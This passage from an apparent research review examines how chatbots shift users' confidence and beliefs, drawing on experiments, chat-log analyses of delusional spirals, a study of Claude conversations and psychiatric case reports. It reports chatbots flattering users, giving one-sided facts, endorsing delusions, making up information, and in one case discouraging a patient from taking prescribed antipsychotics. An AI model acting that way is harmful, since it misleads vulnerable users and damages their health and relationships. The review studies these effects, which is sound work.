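| Study 2, without AI | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Study 2, with AI | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Study 3, without AI | 32% | 28% | 41% |
| Study 3, with AI | 2% | 11% | 88% |
| Study 4, without AI | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Study 4, with AI | 1% | 7% | 92% |

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared beside every question whether or not anyone asked for it, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI.

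People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up right answers they would otherwise have reached. They got between 7% and 11% right, which is about what they would have got by copying the recorded answers. The researchers describe all 18 recorded answers as incorrect, but their answer key accepts two of them, that the turtle is green and that the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wears white. Someone who copied every recording would therefore get up to 11% right on average.

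These experiments show how readily people rely on an AI when they can't easily tell that it is wrong. They don't show how much harm this does in everyday life, because the researchers engineered the errors. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were often right, although all three failed a question about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. If participants had relied as heavily on one of these models, their scores would probably have gone up.

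### How overconfident the AI users were

Only Study 2, with 812 people, measured confidence. Participants rated it from 0 to 100 after every question. Among those who weren't paid for accuracy, mean confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of right answers was 28% without AI and 10% with it.

Subtracting accuracy from confidence gives an overconfidence gap only if both averages cover the same answers. The accuracy figure covers all six questions, so an "I don't know" counts as not right. The paper doesn't report whether mean confidence includes the ratings people gave after an "I don't know". Those ratings would be hard to interpret, since one person might enter 0 for having no idea and another 100 for being sure of not knowing.

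If the average includes "I don't know" answers, people without AI were overconfident by about 2 points and people with AI by about 66. If it covers only the questions people attempted, accuracy without AI rises to about 33%, and that group was underconfident by about 4 points. Overconfidence with AI stays at about 66 points, because people with AI hardly ever said "I don't know". The overconfidence with AI is therefore well established, but the apparently good calibration without AI is less certain.

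The paper's abstract reports that people with AI were correct about a third as often, yet their confidence nearly doubled. These two figures come from different groups. The fall to a third comes from the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, but in the unpaid groups of Study 2, confidence was more than two and a half times as high with AI. Confidence nearly doubled only in the paid groups, from 37.7 to 73.5, and there accuracy fell by about half, from 33% to 17%. The drop in suspension from 44% to 3% can't be paired with a change in confidence either, because it comes from Study 1b, which didn't ask about confidence.

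### What rating confidence does to guessing

Without AI or payment, people suspended judgment on 17% of questions in Study 2, which asked them to rate their confidence, but on 32% to 44% in the four experiments that didn't. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the ratings had encouraged people to guess, so they dropped them from Study 3, and people again suspended judgment more often. The comparison suggests that the ratings reduced suspension, but it isn't conclusive because each experiment recruited different people and nobody was randomly assigned to rate their confidence or not.

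If the ratings did encourage guessing, the extra guesses added few correct answers. People without AI attempted 83% of the questions in Study 2, compared with 68% in Study 3 and 66% in Study 4, but they got almost the same share of all questions right. Those who were freer to say "I don't know" seem to have said it where they would have been wrong. Asking about one of confidence and suspension may therefore suppress the other, which is a problem for researchers who want to measure both.

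### Paying people to be careful

In the paid groups of Study 2, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing. Answering was therefore profitable on average only when the chance of being right was above 50%. People with AI were 73.5% confident on average, so answering seemed profitable to them. Under the payment rule, they would have lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without AI.

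Payment made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and 17% of their answers were right instead of 10%, but they suspended judgment barely more often. In Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, people with AI suspended judgment on 8% of questions, up from 2% without payment, but people without AI did so on 41%.

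The researchers predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on suspending judgment, but none of the three experiments found this. People with AI could still suspend judgment when it paid to do so, but they started from a much lower rate than people without AI.

### An AI that is right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. The study's AI assistant had hidden instructions to answer about half the questions correctly and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to the rest, which makes it possible to compare the AI's good and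 bad effects.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions in a laboratory. Those without AI got 46% right. Those with access to an AI got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny.

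People with AI also rated their overall confidence higher, at 77% compared with 65% for people without it. Access to AI raised confidence by 12 points and accuracy by roughly 5, to about 51% of questions right. People's confidence didn't fall detectably when they happened to receive more wrong answers from the AI.

The third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, asked for confidence after each question. Everyone had access to the AI except on one question, which served as the comparison:

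| | Right answers | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 53% | 78% | 25 points |
| AI available and right | 74% | 82% | 8 points |
| AI available and wrong | 38% | 82% | 44 points |

The 82% is an average over both kinds of question, because confidence didn't differ detectably between them. With AI, the average gap across all questions was about 26 points, almost the same as without it. That average combines a large improvement when the AI was right with a large deterioration when it was wrong.

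When AI was available, each extra 10 points of confidence was still associated with 22% higher odds of answering correctly. But confidence didn't track whether the AI was right, which mattered most for accuracy.

Half of the participants in this experiment earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been correct. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Even with both, participants got only 46% right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64% on the question without AI. Their confidence wasn't reliably lower than that of people who received neither money nor feedback.

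A wrong AI doesn't always make people more confident. In the experiments with consistently wrong assistants described earlier, average confidence fell after the conversation. Participants had already given an answer, so a wrong reply could contradict them. In the film and reflection experiments, participants could consult the AI before forming a view. Nobody has tested whether this difference in timing explains the different results, but it is a reason to expect different results from studies that ask for an answer first.

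### Better scores, similar overestimation

People also overestimate their performance when the AI is useful. In the reasoning-test experiment that Koch described, from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with help from ChatGPT. They got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who took the same test without AI averaged 9.5. In a statistical model fitted to both samples, the people with AI had a stronger tendency to overestimate their performance.

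The second experiment recruited its own group without AI and promised everyone a bonus for accurately estimating their score:

| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| With AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |

Here AI raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so it's misleading to cite this work simply as showing that AI makes people overestimate themselves more.

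There is still a reason for concern, because the overestimate did not shrink as scores rose. One would expect it to, since people usually overestimate themselves less when a test is easier for them, and nobody can estimate a score above 20. People with AI were also bad at telling which of their answers were right. In the first experiment, their confidence averaged 82% on right answers and 77% on wrong ones.

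*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found less cause for concern. In this study, 704 people in five groups, four of which had used AI, predicted their scores on a six-question final test. The group without AI underestimated its scores by 0.9 questions and the other groups by 0.5 to 0.7, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. The groups also didn't differ detectably in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

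### Explanations that sound convincing

*Explaining Too Much* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI's explanations help people notice its mistakes. The study used 559 people and ten law-school problems, chosen so that the AI got only half of them right. One group saw only the AI's answer, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning and could then click a button to see the answer.

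All three groups were overconfident, by 19 points with answers only, 22 with summaries and 27 with full reasoning. Mean confidence, calculated by adding accuracy to these gaps, was between 81% and 83% in every group. Accuracy was lower with full reasoning (55%) than with answers only (62%), but people's confidence didn't drop to match. In every group, the average Brier score was worse than the 0.25 people would have got by saying 50% each time.

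The full reasoning came from a different model than the other groups used, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the lower scores. The experiment also can't show how much of the overconfidence came from using AI, because every group used it.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between a model's confidence in an answer and users' confidence in it. According to Koch, their 301 participants trusted the AI's answers more when the explanations were longer, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A user may take a long explanation as a sign that the model's confidence is high, even when it isn't. Koch also cites the experiment as evidence that stating the model's confidence in well-calibrated numbers can partly reduce overreliance.

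Those numbers need to be accurate, because people may adopt the confidence they see. In an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback reduced it only partly.

### Conversations that make people better informed

In several of these experiments, the AI was wrong unusually often because the researchers wanted to study the effects of its errors. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead tested ordinary chatbots on political facts. The researchers asked 1,147 people in the UK to rate their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics,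 using either a web search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated the statements again.

Researching a topic increased belief in true statements and decreased belief in false ones. The changes were small, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers detected no difference between chatbots and web search. People who used chatbots finished their research about two minutes sooner.

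The result is good evidence that chatbots can inform people, but it doesn't establish that they do so exactly as well as web search. The estimates are uncertain enough that chatbots could be about a third less effective than web search or about 50% more effective. The study also measured agreement, not confidence, so it can't show whether people became better calibrated. Average agreement with false statements could fall even if some people became surer of them.

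In a separate sample of 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed the results compared with ordinary GPT-4o. This suggests that a sycophantic instruction doesn't always damage factual beliefs. Sycophancy could still be harmful, because a model told to be sycophantic may not misstate facts, and the conversations were short.

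Conversations can also weaken false beliefs that people already hold. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that people believed a conspiracy theory less after discussing it with an AI, and that the reduction lasted. Later experiments in *Just the Facts* suggest that evidence caused much of the reduction.

In these conversations, the AI argued against conspiracy theories, so people who moved toward its view generally moved toward the truth. In the film experiments, people who followed the AI usually moved away from the truth. Neither kind of experiment shows the average effect of using a chatbot, which also depends on what people ask and how often the chatbot is right.

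### When accuracy keeps up with confidence

The third experiment by Shaw and Nave gives a rough idea of how reliable an AI has to be. People got 37.7% of questions right when it was wrong and 74.4% when it was right. If $q$ is the share of the AI's answers that are right, their overall accuracy should be:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.377 + 0.367q$$

Without AI, people got 52.7% right, so AI should improve accuracy once $q$ is above about 41%. But AI also raised their confidence by about 5 points, so it has to raise accuracy by more than that to reduce the overconfidence gap, which requires $q$ to be above about 54%. Between 41% and 54%, an AI would make people both more accurate and more overconfident. Even if the AI were always right, the gap would be about 8 points, partly because people didn't always consult or follow it.

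This calculation assumes that people would rely on the AI equally often, and be equally confident, however reliable it was. The experiment tested only an AI that was right about half the time, and people who received feedback would probably adjust. The thresholds would also differ for other tasks. ChatGPT alone got about 68% of the law-school problems right, and the calculation would predict that people who used it would overestimate their scores by less than people without AI, but both groups overestimated by about the same amount.

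In most of the experiments, whether accuracy rose along with confidence depended on how often the AI was right. In the film experiments the AI was nearly always wrong, so confidence rose while accuracy fell. On the law-school problems the AI was right more often than people working alone, so both scores and people's estimates of their own performance rose. But accurate replies don't always make people more accurate. In the rule-discovery experiment, every sequence from the confirming chatbot fit the rule, yet its users became more confident and few found the rule.

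Greater reliability also doesn't help people spot the errors that remain. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and people's confidence still doesn't depend on whether it is right. By the same calculation, their average overconfidence gap would be about 10 points, well below the 25 points without AI, but the gap would still be about 44 points on the 5% of questions the AI gets wrong.

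## Experiments on opinions and personal disputes

People also ask chatbots whether gun control is a good idea, or whether they owe a friend an apology. These questions have no agreed correct answer, but researchers can record whether people changed their position or became more confident in the one they already held.

### Changing sides and moving along the scale

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 Americans each rate 12 factual claims and 12 opinions that people had posted on Reddit. Participants used a slider from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree), which couldn't be set to 50, so they had to take a side. After rating each item, they read a short AI-written message about it and rated it again.

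The researchers subtracted 50 from each rating, so that its sign shows which side someone is on and its distance from zero shows how strongly. Here $x_i$ is the first rating, $x_p$ is the second, and $a$ is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it:

$$\text{switch} = \mathbf{1}[\,x_i x_p<0\,]\qquad\qquad \text{shift} = a\,(x_p-x_i)$$

The switch is 1 if the two ratings have opposite signs, which means that the person changed sides, and 0 otherwise. A positive shift means movement toward the AI's position, and a negative one means movement away from it. Wu and colleagues also sorted the responses into five outcomes. The examples below use the original slider and assume that the AI supports the claim:

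| Outcome | Example | Shift | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip: changes to the AI's side | 40 to 60 | 20 | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement: already on the AI's side, becomes surer | 60 to 80 | 20 | 28.7% |
| Weakening: stays on the other side, becomes less sure | 20 to 40 | 20 | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | 60 to 60 | 0 | 22.1% |
| Deviation: moves away from the AI's position | 80 to 60 | −20 | 19.3% |

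A count of changed minds would include the flips but miss reinforcement and weakening, which together make up 37.7% of responses. It would also miss most of the deviations, which the paper describes as people changing their stance against the AI but defines as any movement away from the AI's position. Across both tasks, the share of ratings on the AI's side rose from about 57% to about 73%, a net gain of 16 points. Since 21% of responses crossed to the AI's side, about 5% must have crossed away from it. The remaining deviations, about 14% of responses, stayed on the same side. People therefore changed sides in about 26% of cases and moved without changing sides in about 52%.

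Some deviations were probably mistakes. Participants misread which side the AI had taken in about a tenth of cases. When Wu and colleagues measured deviations against what participants thought the AI had said, the rate fell to 12.2%.

Average shift measures how strongly the AI pulled people toward its position, but not whether they became surer. The first three examples in the table all have a shift of 20, even though one person changed sides, one became surer and one became less sure. Counting how many people switched sides ignores the size of the shift, so it includes someone who moves from 49 to 51 and leaves out someone who moves from 51 to 99.

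For opinions, the slider also mixes extremity with certainty. A woman who moves from 60 to 80 on whether the city should close her street might want a more complete closure, or she might want the same thing and be more certain about it. This matters less for factual claims, because their ratings are probabilities.

The tone of the message affected ratings and changes of side differently. Neutral messages moved ratings toward the AI's position by 15.6 points on average, compared with 10.6 for hedged messages and 13.2 for emphatic ones, which used phrases like "undoubtedly". Neutral messages also led more people to change sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic messages had no detectable effect on changes of side. Someone who recorded only changes of side might have concluded that emphatic wording makes no difference.

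Some of the reinforcement was warranted. In the factual task, the AI was always right, and the share of participants' answers that were correct rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. People who became more confident because the AI agreed with them were right to begin with, and each message cited at least one source. This doesn't establish that their confidence matched their accuracy afterward, but it makes the 28.7% figure a poor estimate of harm. That figure also combines factual claims with opinions, for which the AI argued for the participant's side half the time and against it the other half.

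### Political conversations with agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

Participants in Wu and colleagues' experiment read one message and couldn't reply. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* studied short conversations and measured extremity and certainty separately.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that began with an experiment in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate some participants' views on gun control and to question others'. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o after it had been given no such instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with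 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. These are small effects, though they came from a single brief chat. The larger figure for certainty doesn't prove that certainty is easier to change, because the two ratings may vary by different amounts from person to person. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

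Disagreeable chatbots lowered both extremity and certainty, according to the paper's abstract. Extremity fell by 2.28 points compared with the control group. Iyer gives figures for the other three effects but not for the fall in certainty.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested whether these effects came from the facts chatbots presented or from validation. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots offered facts, while others only agreed or disagreed. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots offered facts. The researchers concluded that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

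If that is right, a chatbot could make people more certain without flattering them. Its facts could all be true, as in the simulation where a chatbot restricted to true statements still misled users by choosing which ones to mention. Participants would also have had trouble correcting for this selection, because they tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

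Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This resembles overplacement, or overrating oneself relative to others. Even without testing anyone's intelligence, the increase seems unwarranted, because a chatbot that validates everyone provides no information about who is intelligent. The case for calling the political effect "overconfidence" is weaker. People became more certain, but views on abortion can't be scored as right or wrong, so the experiments can't show that their certainty exceeded their accuracy.

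### Who was in the right?

Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but participants didn't know that. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's behavior. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior.

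Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were "in the right" and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic replies:

| | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
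| Imagined dispute, second experiment | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These differences are much larger than the political ones, but some of them are differences in stance. In the first experiment, participants' ratings of how right they were averaged about 62% higher with the sycophantic reply, which implies averages of about 5.3 with that reply and 3.3 without it. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average one group thought they were right and the other thought they were wrong. For real conflicts, the implied averages are about 5.2 and 4.2. Both are above the midpoint, so this result looks more like a difference in conviction, although averages can't show how many individuals would have crossed the midpoint.

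The comparison also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the sycophantic replies, because the other replies disapproved of the participant's behavior. Part of each difference may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, but report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict provides a rough standard. People who read the sycophantic reply felt more strongly that they were right, even though most outsiders thought they were wrong. The real conflicts have no such verdict, and neither the chatbot nor the researchers heard from the other person. Some participants may have behaved well, and for them the disapproving chatbot could have been the harmful one.

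Willingness to apologize is only an intention, but the researchers also looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person. Among those who had received sycophantic replies, 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Writing an apology for an experiment is easier than making one in person, but the difference appeared in what people wrote and not just in how they rated themselves.

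The replies' content seems to have mattered more than their style. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Making a reply warm and humanlike did not detectably change how right people felt, and neither did telling them that a human had written it.

### AI advice that moved people away from their first leaning

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides the strongest evidence against the idea that chatbots push everyone further in the direction they already lean. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money for a year, and whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. After reading about each decision, they said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without AI, talk to a default chatbot first,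 or talk to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

Even the default chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favored the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot like this would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

Without AI, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version reduced it by only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. Sycophancy therefore pushed people toward their initial leanings, but something else outweighed it in the default chatbot. The researchers think this was useful information, including considerations people had overlooked.

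The size of the reduction is open to question because three of the decisions offered only two options, and random noise alone would tend to bring the groups together on those. When the researchers replaced those choices with participants' ratings of how likely a given option was to be best, the estimated reduction fell to 0.13. The direction was fairly consistent, however, with estimates showing a narrower gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only evidence of a wider gap, on how much people would pay for coffee, was borderline.

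The researchers measured confidence in two ways. First, they asked how certain people were that their decision, or one very close to it, was the best for them. The default chatbot increased this certainty by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with right answers and by 0.12 on tasks that depended on personal preferences. Second, they asked how sure people were that the best choice lay on a particular side of a fixed point, such as above $1.50 when giving money away. On that measure, the default chatbot had no detectable effect on the gap between people with opposite leanings.

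Someone who first leaned toward giving away most of the $3 might therefore settle on giving $1.80 and be more certain of it than she would have been of a larger gift. A researcher who looked only at choices would count hers as less polarized and miss the increase in her certainty.

On tasks with right answers, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, so they had some reason to be more certain. But standard deviations of error and of certainty are different units, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give an overconfidence gap. On tasks that depended on preferences, the paper treats greater certainty as a sign of better decisions. That doesn't follow, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty at least as much as the default one but reduced errors less.

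### Why the findings differ

These experiments mostly agree on the effects of making a chatbot more sycophantic, but they use different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. The political experiments included a control group, and their clear effects came from chatbots told to agree or disagree. GPT-4o without such instructions didn't significantly increase extremity, which is consistent with the decision experiment, where the default chatbot didn't push people apart.

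An ordinary chatbot may be more sycophantic about some topics than others. In the experiment on real conflicts, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. The default chatbot had much the same effect as one designed to validate people, and people engaged less deeply with their problem than when a chatbot challenged them. Hall and Hart measured enjoyment and engagement, so their experiment doesn't show that the default chatbot made anyone more certain. But it does suggest that default chatbots are closer to the sycophantic ones in these experiments when the topic is personal than when it is political.

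The topic also determines what a chatbot can add. When a user is deciding how to invest, the chatbot may provide information about risk that she lacks, and this could outweigh its tendency to agree. When she describes an argument with her sister, almost all the chatbot's information about the sister comes from the user. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) contrasted the research by Cheng and colleagues with an argument by the *Financial Times* data editor that AI tends to move people toward mainstream consensus and expert judgment. Both could be true, because experts have a consensus on vaccines but not on who started a family argument.

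The experiments also differ in outcome. People can end up closer together and still become more certain, as they did with the default chatbot in the decision experiment. This result is consistent with the finding that sycophantic chatbots increase certainty about politics, but it counts against assuming that greater certainty always comes with more extreme choices.

The results also seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again, and participants in the political experiments also preferred sycophantic chatbots. But in the decision experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the default one. The likely explanation is again that the experiments made different comparisons. People may prefer agreement to being told they are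 wrong, but not want more of it than an ordinary chatbot already gives.

The evidence is more consistent on what makes sycophancy influential. In the decision experiment, the share of arguments on the user's side predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did. Similarly, one-sided facts mattered in the political experiment but validation alone didn't, and a warm tone made no difference to people's views of a conflict. Removing compliments from a chatbot's replies might therefore make it less pleasant without reducing users' certainty.

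### What greater certainty can show without an answer key

Random assignment partly makes up for the lack of correct answers to check opinions against. In the gun-control experiment, the researchers randomly chose who got the sycophantic chatbot, so those participants had no better grounds for their views at the start than the control group did. They became about 4 points more certain because of an instruction to the chatbot that has no bearing on whether gun control is a good idea.

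Like the readers who trusted Dorst's inverted quiz answers, the participants may have been rational. But their certainty then depended on a selection of facts that would have favored the other side if they had started with the opposite opinion.

The same argument applies to the disagreeable chatbots, which also made people's certainty depend on an instruction. The experiments can show that a one-sided conversation changed people's certainty, but not how certain they should have been. If people who discuss their pets are already too sure of their views on gun control, a chatbot that makes them less sure could be helping them.

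What people became more certain about also matters. In the decision experiment, people reported how certain they were that a choice was best given their own preferences. A conversation can legitimately increase that certainty by helping someone work out what she wants, even if she learns nothing new about the world. Feeling "in the right" about a conflict is different because it also implies something about the other person. If two sisters each described their argument to a sycophantic chatbot, both might become more certain that the other was mostly to blame, even though at most one of them could be right.

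## Evidence from real conversations and case reports

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional in an experiment, so evidence about the most serious cases comes from chat logs and medical records. These show what people and chatbots wrote to each other, but rarely how sure the people were of what they wrote.

### Chat logs from 19 users who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some sent their logs through an online survey, and others through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel AI has harmed them. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion.

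The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check the messages for 28 behaviors they had defined, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. On average across users, chatbots gave affirmation or encouragement in 65% of their messages, told users that they or their ideas had great significance in 37.5%, and endorsed a delusion in 29%. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their own messages.

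Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reported that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. That category includes messages that only summarized what the user had said, so the 29% figure better indicates how often chatbots supported false beliefs.

Gemini's labels matched the majority view of human raters for 78% of the 560 labels they checked. But for endorsing a delusion, the check covered only 20 user messages and 20 chatbot messages. Most raters agreed with Gemini on 8 of the 12 user messages and 9 of the 12 chatbot messages it had marked. Because Gemini marked some messages that most raters would not have and missed a few others, the true rates could be higher or lower.

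Some users' statements changed drastically. One person began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics with a chatbot, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies.

However, the study didn't measure whether users grew surer of beliefs they already held. Conviction is part of how psychiatrists define a delusion, which is a fixed belief that doesn't change in light of conflicting evidence. The study instead assigned its label based on how implausible a statement was and whether the user seemed to mean it. Someone who went from 60% to 99% sure that they had invented faster-than-light travel could have received the same label at both points.

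### How delusional messages followed one another

*The Dynamics of Delusion* used the same logs and labels to predict which messages would endorse a delusion. Its equation for user messages has this form:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_C z_C + \beta_U z_U$$

$p$ is the chance that the user's next message endorses a delusion, and $\alpha$ sets the user's baseline. The chatbot's earlier delusional messages add to $z_C$ and the user's own add to $z_U$, but each message counts for less as the conversation continues. The weights $\beta_C$ and $\beta_U$ set how strongly $z_C$ and $z_U$ affect $p$.

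On average, the chatbot's earlier messages raised the odds of a delusional user message by nearly half, about as much as the user's own earlier messages did. If the chance of such a message would otherwise be 5%, roughly the statistical model's baseline, this raises it to about 7%. The chatbot's influence was stronger when its delusional replies came close together. For 14% of user messages, that influence multiplied the odds by at least 2.7.

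According to the paper, chatbots influenced users for longer than users influenced chatbots. But a single chatbot message lost half its influence within one user turn, so a lasting effect required repetition. The chatbots did tend to repeat themselves, as their earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that they would produce another.

These timing patterns don't prove that the AI's replies caused what users wrote. If a conversation moves from dinner plans to a theory of consciousness, the user and the AI may both start making delusional statements because the topic has changed.

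### How often Claude risked distorting users' beliefs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at ordinary use. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. One measure was "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. One Claude model screened out conversations where this was very unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. The paper gives the rate for severe cases, and a summary by Anthropic gives all three:

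| Level | What the chatbot does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Flatters the user or leaves a minor error uncorrected, such as a mistaken statistic | About 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged or gives biased information | About 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or makes up information | About 1 in 1,300 |

These levels describe the chatbot's behavior, not what the user came to believe. For example, a conversation counts as severe if someone worries that common symptoms mean a rare disease and Claude confirms it without caveats. The user might still doubt the diagnosis.

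The researchers looked separately for signs that users had adopted false beliefs, such as a user saying "you've opened my eyes" or acting on the belief. They found these signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Some users ended relationships or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them, and most still expressed belief rather than regret. The true rate could be higher, because people don't always tell a chatbot what they did next.

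In conversations rated moderate or severe, Claude mostly validated beliefs the user already had and rarely made things up. The beliefs at risk were most often about what other people thought or felt. The potential for distortion usually grew during the conversation, for example as users added new claims to a theory. Users can elaborate a theory without becoming surer of it, so this growth doesn't measure confidence either.

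More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" passes even when a human would choose "severe". Severe cases are also rare, so even a small error rate can inflate their number. If the model wrongly rated just one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of all cases counted as severe. On the other hand, the screening step removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. I would treat the rates as rough orders of magnitude.

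Users didn't seem to notice the problem. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with signs that the user had adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that relied on complaints to find such conversations would probably miss many of them.

### Case reports and collected accounts

Case reports give more detail about the person involved. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He slept about five hours over six nights and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

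He spent much of this time talking to GPT-4o and later gave the doctors a transcript. The chatbot told him he might be at the frontier of human consciousness. It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. He declined the drug and said that advice from a chatbot had influenced him. Some of its other advice was sensible, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan.

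Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness. But the case does include a description of how certain he felt, which the chat logs usually lack. After recovering, he wrote that he had believed he was "thinking more clearly than ever" and had started ignoring his family, friends and doctors. He wrote this from memory, after coming to see the episode as psychosis.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a mission. His symptoms improved little after six weeks of medication, and he began spending most evenings alone with an AI. His delusions seem to have started before the heavy chatbot use, which could have resulted from his illness, helped it persist, or both.

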